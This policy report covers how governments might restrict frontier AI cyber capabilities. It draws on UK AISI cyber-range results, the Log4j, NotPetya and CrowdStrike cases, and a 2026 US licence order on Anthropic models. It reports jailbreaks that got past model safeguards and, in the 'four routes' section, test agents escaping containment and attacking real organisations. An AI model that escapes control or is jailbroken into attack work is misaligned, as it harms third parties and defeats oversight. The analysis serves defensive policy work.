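# Protecting a country's digital infrastructure from advanced AI: national restrictions and international controls

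## The threat, the available controls and the measure of success

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading ones can find flaws in software, and some can exploit those flaws to break into systems, so access to them has become a matter of national security. In June 2026 the United States began to require a licence before non-Americans could use Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, as iTnews reported in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks* (2026). This requirement was an access restriction, meaning a rule or company decision that limits who may use a model, for what, or from where.

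Such a restriction aims to keep a powerful tool away from attackers, but how far it can protect a particular country is much less clear. The companies that build frontier models are mainly in two supplier countries, the United States and China. Most other countries are importing countries, which depend on foreign models and usually on foreign software and cloud services. Many of the people who attack their networks also live abroad.

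### How people reach a model

Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send a request over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer can read the request, refuse it, keep a record of it and close the user's account.

The other way is to hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), and nobody can recall those copies. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would be in the same position. This matters a great deal to a government because the developer can't cut off a user who has the weights.

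Developers that run their own servers use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, such as a prompt that disguises an attack as harmless work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse more reliably. It also widened its monitoring of high-risk users and set a stricter limit for accounts that it judged risky. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails to refuse roughly one request in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying until OpenAI's monitoring detects the account. The refusal rate also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI included in the tests.

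### What models can do against a network

The worry for networks is models that act as agents, carrying out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's NCSC passed on Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix yet exists) and turn them into working exploits. Developers' claims about their own products need checking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, does this and has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

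UK AISI runs two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks check one skill at a time, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to chain many such skills together. AISI's first widely noticed range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

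A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later state of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to read much into the exact fractions. But the model improved without a change of name, so a rule that lists models by name, or a single test before release, can miss a jump of this size.

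Both ranges were easy targets because they had no active defenders or defensive tooling, the model started with network access, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would get through a well-defended one.

The institute then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

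Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test environment. The range simulates a company that keeps its corporate, management and research systems in three separate Windows domains, with endpoint protection on the machines and signed or encrypted traffic between them. The models had no login credentials, and UK AISI told them only to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research domain. They formed hypotheses about the services in their way, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168.

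The list of caveats is long, and some of them matter more than others:

- UK AISI had switched the models' safeguards off, so the result describes what the models are able to do and not what an ordinary customer would get from them.
- A mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start. They skipped the break-in from outside.
- One Windows protection for stored credentials was off, because it worked badly on the simulated machines.
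- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and no old equipment.
- No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.

The missing defenders seem the most important omission, since a 15-hour run gives an alert security team a long time to notice something. The missing clutter, by contrast, makes the test harder than a real attack, because intruders often get in through old and forgotten machines. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he called it "perhaps likely" that the latest models, working unaided, could compromise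 a portion of Britain's company networks, given their usual standard of security, Help Net Security reported. The evidence supports this weaker claim fairly well, and the claim is alarming enough for an official because a country's systems include many ordinary networks.

Tests on real products suggest a limit to what models can do. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels do not quite match what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. OpenAI reserves its top danger level, "Critical", for a model that can develop zero-day exploits in many hardened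 real-world critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule that level out, and in September it classed the model as Critical.

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). It said that frontier models would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies advised businesses to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, remove unsupported equipment, tighten control of logins, and rehearse for a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves. They did not propose limiting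 who may use the models, although the American order was only days old. Their advice makes sense only if attackers will have such tools sooner or later.

In November Richard Horne, the head of the British NCSC, also said that the coming rise in incidents would result from old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale, not from new kinds of attack. The Straits Times carried his remarks in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He named China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

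### Four routes of harm

An access rule acts on a person's link to a model, so its value depends on how the harm arrives. There are four routes.

The simplest threat is a domestic user who misuses an account with an AI developer, probably with a jailbreak. A user in another jurisdiction can do the same. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that sells cyber services, describes the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, in which an AI did nearly all the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model.

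An attacker running open or stolen weights doesn't need an account, and no developer can see what he does with the model or turn it off. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months on UK AISI's cyber tests, so an attacker using one has a weaker tool.

In the last route, an agent run by its developer or an official tester can act beyond its instructions, without any malicious user. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents under test there, with internet access and some filters off, had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous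 capabilities* (2026) describes what the institute changed before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of each run, and a review of how it designs the tests.

What a national access rule can do about each route depends on whether the country writing it is home to the developer.

| Route | Rule of the developer's home country | Rule of an importing country |
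|---|---|---|
| User at home | Binds both the user and the developer | Binds the user; closing the account takes the foreign developer's cooperation |
| User abroad | Works through the developer, as far as it can tell who and where the user is | No hold on the user, and little on the developer |
| Open or stolen weights | Can stop the next release or require better protection against theft; cannot recall copies | Can punish use at home; no hold on copies abroad |
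| Developer's own agent | Misses it, because the developer has permission to use the model | Misses it, and has little authority over the developer's laboratory |

The supplier country has better controls, but only over models that its own companies build. An American rule does not close an account on a Chinese developer's servers, and the same is true in reverse. Access rules also do not stop a runaway agent, however many countries sign them. Reducing that risk takes rules about how developers contain and monitor their own systems. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the British NCSC, called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

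### Restricting, testing and judging the result

A unilateral control is one that a single government adopts without matching action by others. A multilateral control is one that several governments adopt together. A group of three governments that includes both supplier countries could close more accounts than a group of thirty that includes neither.

Testing a model is also different from restricting access to it. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its release to customers. A government can learn from this what the model can do, but the test protects a network only if somebody acts on the result, for example by delaying the release or warning the people who must patch their systems. The design of the test should depend on which route to harm worries the government. A test with safeguards off measures the capabilities a thief would have after stealing the weights,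 while a test with safeguards on comes closer to measuring what a hostile customer would get. Neither measures whether an agent will stay within its instructions, which requires a separate test.

Three questions serve to judge any of these controls.

One measure of a control is how much capability it denies attackers, compared with the best tool they could still get. Suppose that in April 2026 a rule had withheld Mythos Preview but left Opus 4.6 on sale. Attackers would have lost an average of 6 steps out of 32 on UK AISI's range. If capability were measured by completed attacks instead, they would have lost all of it, because no earlier model had finished the range. Both results are accurate, so an official who has not chosen a measure in advance can make the same rule look trivial or decisive.

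The protection window is the time between restricting a capability and attackers obtaining its equivalent. Defenders cannot count on it staying open. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in a commentary that Mythos belongs to a class of capability that is likely to spread, not a single model that can be contained, and cites rival systems from OpenAI and China's 360 Digital Security Group. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

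Restricting access to models can hinder defenders, because finding a flaw takes the same ability whether the finder means to exploit it or repair it. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how UK AISI used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems. After the American order, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether, and security experts protested in an open letter that this hurt defenders while adversaries already had models nearly as capable.

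Their objection connects the three questions. A protection window is useful only if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find. If the restriction also denies defenders the best tool for finding flaws, most of those flaws may remain when the window ends.

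## Finding out which national systems depend on foreign suppliers

To repair flaws before attackers exploit them, a government has to know which software its essential services run on and who can repair it. It also needs this knowledge to judge what an access restriction could achieve, because failures can start with an attacker, a supplier's mistake or a foreign government's order.

### Building the inventory

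It makes sense to start from services, such as electricity, hospital care, payments and emergency calls, because a list of computers doesn't show which ones matter. For each service, officials ask what it needs to run, and then what each of those things needs. A hospital needs its patient records. The records program needs a cloud host and a login service, and it contains components that its vendor did not write. Vendors can list these components in a software bill of materials.

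For each entry the official records who can patch it, who can switch it off and whose law binds those people. For an invented hospital in an importing country, part of the result might look like this:

| What the hospital relies on | Who can patch it | Who can switch it off | Whose law binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free logging component inside the records program | Volunteers abroad write the fix; the program's vendor has to build it in | Nobody | The home countries of the volunteers and of the vendor |
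| Cloud host and login service | The provider | The provider | The provider's home country, and the hospital's for business done there |
| Security software on each computer | Its vendor, by automatic update | Its vendor, on purpose or by mistake | The vendor's home country |
| Firm that maintains the scanners remotely | The firm or the manufacturer | The firm, or a thief with its passwords | The firm's home country |
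| Internet link | The network operator | The operator, or whoever cuts the cable | Every country that the link crosses |
| AI model that drafts letters | The developer | The developer, or its government | The developer's home country |

The hospital is not in either of the two middle columns. It can install a fix once someone sends one, and it can prepare to work without the listed item for a while. So it helps to add a column for how long the service could keep running using paper and telephone.

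No ministry can trace everything at once, so the first entries to examine are those that appear under several services, such as a login provider that the hospitals, the tax office and the railway all use.

### Components that every country shares

The logging component in the table is modelled on Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that a member of the open-source community had proposed. Years later, people discovered that the feature let an attacker who got a suitable message into the log make the machine fetch and run code of the attacker's choosing.

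According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an American government inquiry, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Apache's volunteers worked on the fix in public. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit on WeChat. The Board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from the draft fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the fix the next day, earlier than planned, and had to release three more versions that month as researchers found further flaws. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

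The vulnerable Log4j code was the same everywhere, so a single exploit worked against systems in every country, and defenders everywhere began racing attackers on the same day. Buying from domestic companies would not have helped much, because a German cloud provider that used Log4j had to wait for the same volunteers for a fix as an American one.

Log4j is open-source code that anyone may change, so a government could in principle have written its own fix. But for most commercial products that contain Log4j, only the vendor can add the fix. With closed software, a government cannot even write the fix, because the vendor keeps the source code. A country with excellent engineers may therefore still have to wait for a foreign vendor.

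Once the fix existed, defenders had to find out where they needed it. Log4j has no customer list, and many organisations did not know which of their products contained it. One American cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about 18 years of work for one person. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. The Board recommended accurate inventories and better tools for producing software bills of materials.

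The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but it warned that nobody collects reliable figures on such attacks and that vulnerable copies might remain in use for a decade or longer. Log4j is therefore better evidence of the burden of having no inventory than of the harm a shared flaw does.

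The case also shows that the "whose law" column should include the country where the person who finds a flaw works. China requires companies to report flaws to the government, and the Board worried that Beijing could learn of serious ones before anybody had fixed them. In this case, the Chinese government said, Alibaba informed the ministry only on 13 December, after the flaw was public. But the person who found the flaw and reported it properly was an engineer in China, so an access restriction can also hinder foreign defenders whose work protects American networks.

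### Suppliers that can change a customer's machines

Many programs update themselves, so the supplier can change what runs on a customer's computer without asking each time. Most fixes arrive this way, but an attacker could also use updates to gain access to the computer.

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how the attackers planted a backdoor in the program and released destructive malware known as NotPetya through it. The Ukrainian government had required vendors in the country to use M.E.Doc, so the state had helped to create a single point of failure. Multinational companies caught the malware through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that NotPetya used to spread, but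 the malware could infect one unpatched computer, collect the passwords stored there and use them to enter patched ones.

Eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported combined losses of about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck lost $670 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and used manual processes to keep about 80% of its volume moving in the meantime. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the eight companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, a figure they call conservative. Those losses fell mainly on customers with few other suppliers.

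The researchers lacked data on Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals, so their total omits most of the harm to Ukraine, Russia's target. They also found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, which suggests that officials need not trace every commercial chain to its end. Still, some links are surprising, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's dependence on Ukrainian tax software, which emerged when Merck became unable to supply the agency with vaccines. The later journal version of the study, *Pirates without Borders* (2023), reports that affected customers dropped the companies that NotPetya had hit and moved to suppliers with stronger security. Customers of a dominant cloud or security company may not have an alternative supplier.

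On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American company whose software watches computers for intruders, sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency services in several countries had trouble.

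*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by checking remotely which of their internet services still responded. It detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. The method can't show what happened on the wards, since staff may have worked around the failures. But the failures are unlikely to be a coincidence, because one of the two kinds of connection the team tracked normally failed about 6 times a day and failed 128 times on 19 July, the day of the outage.

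Recovery was slow because the crashed computers couldn't start up to download a fix, so somebody had to go to each one and repair it by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

No restriction on AI models would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update that the company withdrew after 78 minutes. But the accident is as informative as an attack for an inventory of foreign suppliers. An attacker who took control of such an update channel, as the Russians did with the Ukrainian accounting software M.E.Doc, would reach the same machines and would not withdraw the update.

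### Control of a hub

The EU relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), drawing on the Draghi report on competitiveness and the Commission's own 2025 progress report. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Three American companies have more than 70%.

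The 80% figure covers everything from chips to patents, so it roughly shows the scale of the dependence but doesn't identify which services would stop. The cloud figure is more useful because it points to three companies under one country's law. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) warns that in such a position the supply may fail, and the data and the service may be subject to foreign law. Both risks are harder to avoid because there are no competitive European alternatives.

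Political scientists call a state's exploitation of such dependence "weaponized interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it also has domestic institutions that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. In 2019 the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, if they agreed among themselves. Farrell and Newman thought the United States could monitor the internet without anyone's consent but lacked the institutions to cut another country off from it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept by the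 bargaining advantage a hub brings, which a state can have without cutting anyone off.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several hubs and dependence to run in both directions, so a state that used its position to hurt others would also hurt itself. That may be true of trade as a whole, but it does little to protect a hospital whose only cloud provider is American.

A more serious criticism is that the theory assumes states control the hubs, when private companies run them. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) does not set out to refute Farrell and Newman, but its account of AI supports this criticism. It describes a handful of companies that decide who may use advanced AI and on what terms, largely out of reach of governments. Nvidia, for example, supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres. If Weymouth is right, an official who reads only foreign statutes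 will misjudge the risk, because a company can refuse service without being asked to by its government, or resist a government request to do so. The Fable 5 episode partly supports both views, since Washington imposed the licence rule but Anthropic decided on the full withdrawal. The "who can switch it off" column should therefore name both the company and its government.

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require governments to carry out sovereignty risk assessments, which are similar to the inventory described here. Euronews (2026) reports that the draft's strictest tier would in effect bar non-European companies from public contracts in sectors such as defence and healthcare, to prevent a foreign government from using a "kill switch". That would address one column of the table. The US government can't order a European cloud provider to shut down a hospital as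 directly as it could order an American one, but the European provider probably runs much of the same open-source code, and a flaw in that code would expose it just as badly.

### Two sums on exposure and reach

Small risks add up quickly when a service relies on many components. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 20 components and that each has an independent 2% chance per year of a flaw that somebody exploits. Each component has a 98% chance of getting through the year, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance of at least one exploited flaw is therefore about 33%.

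The result assumes that the components fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 contain the same library and can fail only through it. The chance of a failure in a given year drops to 2%, but all 20 then fail together. With independent components, the chance that at least two have an exploited flaw in the same year is only 6%. Shared code can thus make bad years rarer but far worse, and an official who looks only at the 33% will miss this. If better AI models raised each component's yearly risk from 2% to 4%, the 33% would become 56%.

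The other calculation estimates how much a national access rule could reduce attacks. Suppose the rule reaches 15% of capable attackers, because the rest use foreign or open-weight models, and stops 80% of those it reaches. Attacks then fall by 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%. This assumes that all attackers are equally active, that those who lose access don't find another tool, and that nobody takes their place. If half of the attackers stopped by the rule switched to an open-weight model and carried on as before, attacks would fall by only 6%.

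Limited reach weakens the rule more than imperfect enforcement does. Stopping every attacker within its reach would cut attacks by only 15%, while doubling the reach to 30% at the old success rate would cut them by 24%. Bringing in other countries could therefore reduce attacks further, provided that they have authority over models that attackers use.

If the yearly risk to each component fell in line with the number of attacks, from 2% to 1.76%, the chance of at least one exploited flaw would fall from 33% to 30%. Even this overstates the rule's effect, because the remaining attackers could exploit the same flaws. Removing five of the 20 components would reduce the chance to 26% without the rule, though it can be very hard to remove a component that a service relies on.

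### Usual mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count only direct suppliers. The inventory then lists the companies that have contracts with the state but not the components inside their products, so when another flaw like the one in Log4j is discovered, staff have to ask every vendor whether its products contain the affected component. Leaving out components also makes the risk look much too low. If the official has listed 20 components but the service relies on 100, the chance of an exploited flaw in a year is 87% on the assumptions above, not 33%.

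Ranking suppliers by market share or number of machines is another mistake. CrowdStrike, for example, would have ranked near the bottom of a list by number of machines. A sign of this mistake is an inventory that records how much the state buys from each supplier but not which services would stop without that supplier.

Officials also confuse the location of a data centre with control over it. A contract may require the data to stay in the country while the provider's staff abroad hold the administrator accounts and send out the updates. Officials should ask who could lock a hospital, for example, out of its own systems. If their records list only the data centre's address, nobody has checked who controls those systems.

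A backup supplier may fail along with the main one if both use the same login service or security software. Tracing each supplier's full chain of dependencies can reveal this overlap. Otherwise, people may discover it only when both suppliers fail at the same time.

Even an accurate inventory goes out of date. Vendors change components with each new release, and a hospital may start using a foreign AI model without telling the ministry. An official can check for this with little effort by picking ten entries every few months and asking the people who run each service whether its entry is still correct.

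## Restricting models from the country that builds them

A country has little control over the foreign suppliers in its inventory, but a country that builds AI models can give orders to its own developers. In June 2026 the United States used this power against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off the same day for all customers worldwide.

### Five restrictions, from mild to strict

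The mildest restriction is to sell a model to everyone but build in safeguards. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June. Small AI systems called classifiers check requests to the model and its answers, and block those that look like harmful cyber work. Anthropic accepts that they also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer real attacks. It set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

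A developer can also give vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic does so through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations that use its models for defensive security work. Members include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and some organisations outside the United States. Only a small number of them received Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. An organisation that is too small or obscure to join has to use the filtered model and deal with its false alarms.

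In a staged release, selected partners get the model before everyone else. This gives them time to look for flaws before attackers have the same tool. Requiring an export licence is stricter, since the developer may not give foreigners access until the government agrees. The strictest choice is to withdraw the model altogether.

| Restriction | Who enforces it | What the developer must know about users |
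|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in a public model | The developer | What they ask for, and whether an account shows a pattern of misuse |
| Less restricted version for vetted defenders | The developer, sometimes with the government's advice | Which organisation is asking, what it defends and whether it controls its own staff |
| Release in stages | The developer, by choice or at the government's request | Who the first users are; nothing extra once the model is on general sale |
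| Export licence | The government, with criminal and civil penalties | The nationality and residence status of every user, including the developer's own staff |
| Withdrawal | The developer, by choice or under legal pressure | Nothing |

Of these measures, a licence rule requires a developer to know the most about its users, while withdrawing the model requires no such knowledge. A developer that cannot determine its users' nationalities may therefore have to withdraw the model to comply with a licence rule, even if the government wanted only the milder measure.

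### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before it acted against Anthropic, the administration took a much gentler approach. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told several agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

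The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. This part of the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

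The argument over 14, 30 or 90 days was about the government's head start over the partners. For a bank or a power company, the time between the partners' access and the public release matters more, because it can then repair its systems with a tool attackers don't yet have. The order sets no minimum for this interval.

The order does aim to give more defenders access to the models. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that officials had already pressed for wider use of Anthropic's Mythos by federal agencies to test their own networks.

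The law firm Ropes & Gray doubted that the framework would stay voluntary in practice, since companies that didn't join might face informal pressure. It also pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a secret threshold. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be handing their models to an American intelligence agency.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

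On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

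Americans could legally keep using both models. But the rule took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Nationality is hard to check because a connection shows at most roughly where a user is. The rule let an American in Paris use Fable 5 but not a French tourist in Boston. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic could have asked its direct customers for passports and still not have known who was using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business might break the rule if its internal tools or automated agents passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

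On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the legal authority and the technical evidence, whether other models on sale had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. An official drafting such an order should be able to answer the last question before sending the order, because otherwise the developer has to guess what to fix.

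The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if the worry was about unknown users, since the government could list everyone who had Mythos 5.

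The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before the order and was then off sale for 19.

In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that had worried the government. It also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It offered computing power for joint research and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard, including a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. All this comes from Anthropic's own announcement, which does not separate what the government required from what the company volunteered.

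The US government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on wider access for Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Allies that used the model for their own defence had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to reach an agreement.

### When use of a model counts as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately about a new licence requirement. Jeffrey Kessler heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules. He told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The procedure is fast enough for an emergency, but nobody outside the Commerce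 Department has to check the reasoning.

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a visiting French colleague, this can count as a "deemed export" to France, even though the designs stay in California. This is why the letter could cover foreigners inside the United States.

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. It is far from clear that a chatbot's answer counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sees only the reply to a prompt, never the model's weights, design or source code. Giving a foreign employee the weights would probably be a release.

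Past practice favours the same reading. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without transferring the technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

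The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering commercial software. A determined engineer can recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover such programs. The comparison is good but not conclusive, since a court might think that copying a frontier model is easier or more dangerous.

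The order was also broader than one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited. That provision deals with military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about those services, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide rule on that ground. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The controls ended a week later.

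A later rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS (2026) announced in mid-November, avoids this problem. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The licence is for the chips, so BIS doesn't have to argue that using a distant computer is an export. Data centres must find out who owns their corporate customers, which is much easier than establishing each user's nationality.

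The November rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that earlier rule. The November rule does not regulate who may use a frontier model.

### The dispute over the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

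Anthropic says that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also says that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the order withheld a capability that anyone could still get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

A test that every model passes is too easy to show which one is stronger. Anthropic's comparison therefore supports its claim that the reported results were harmless, but it does not show what the same technique could have got Fable 5 to do on a harder target. The company says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but outsiders cannot verify this.

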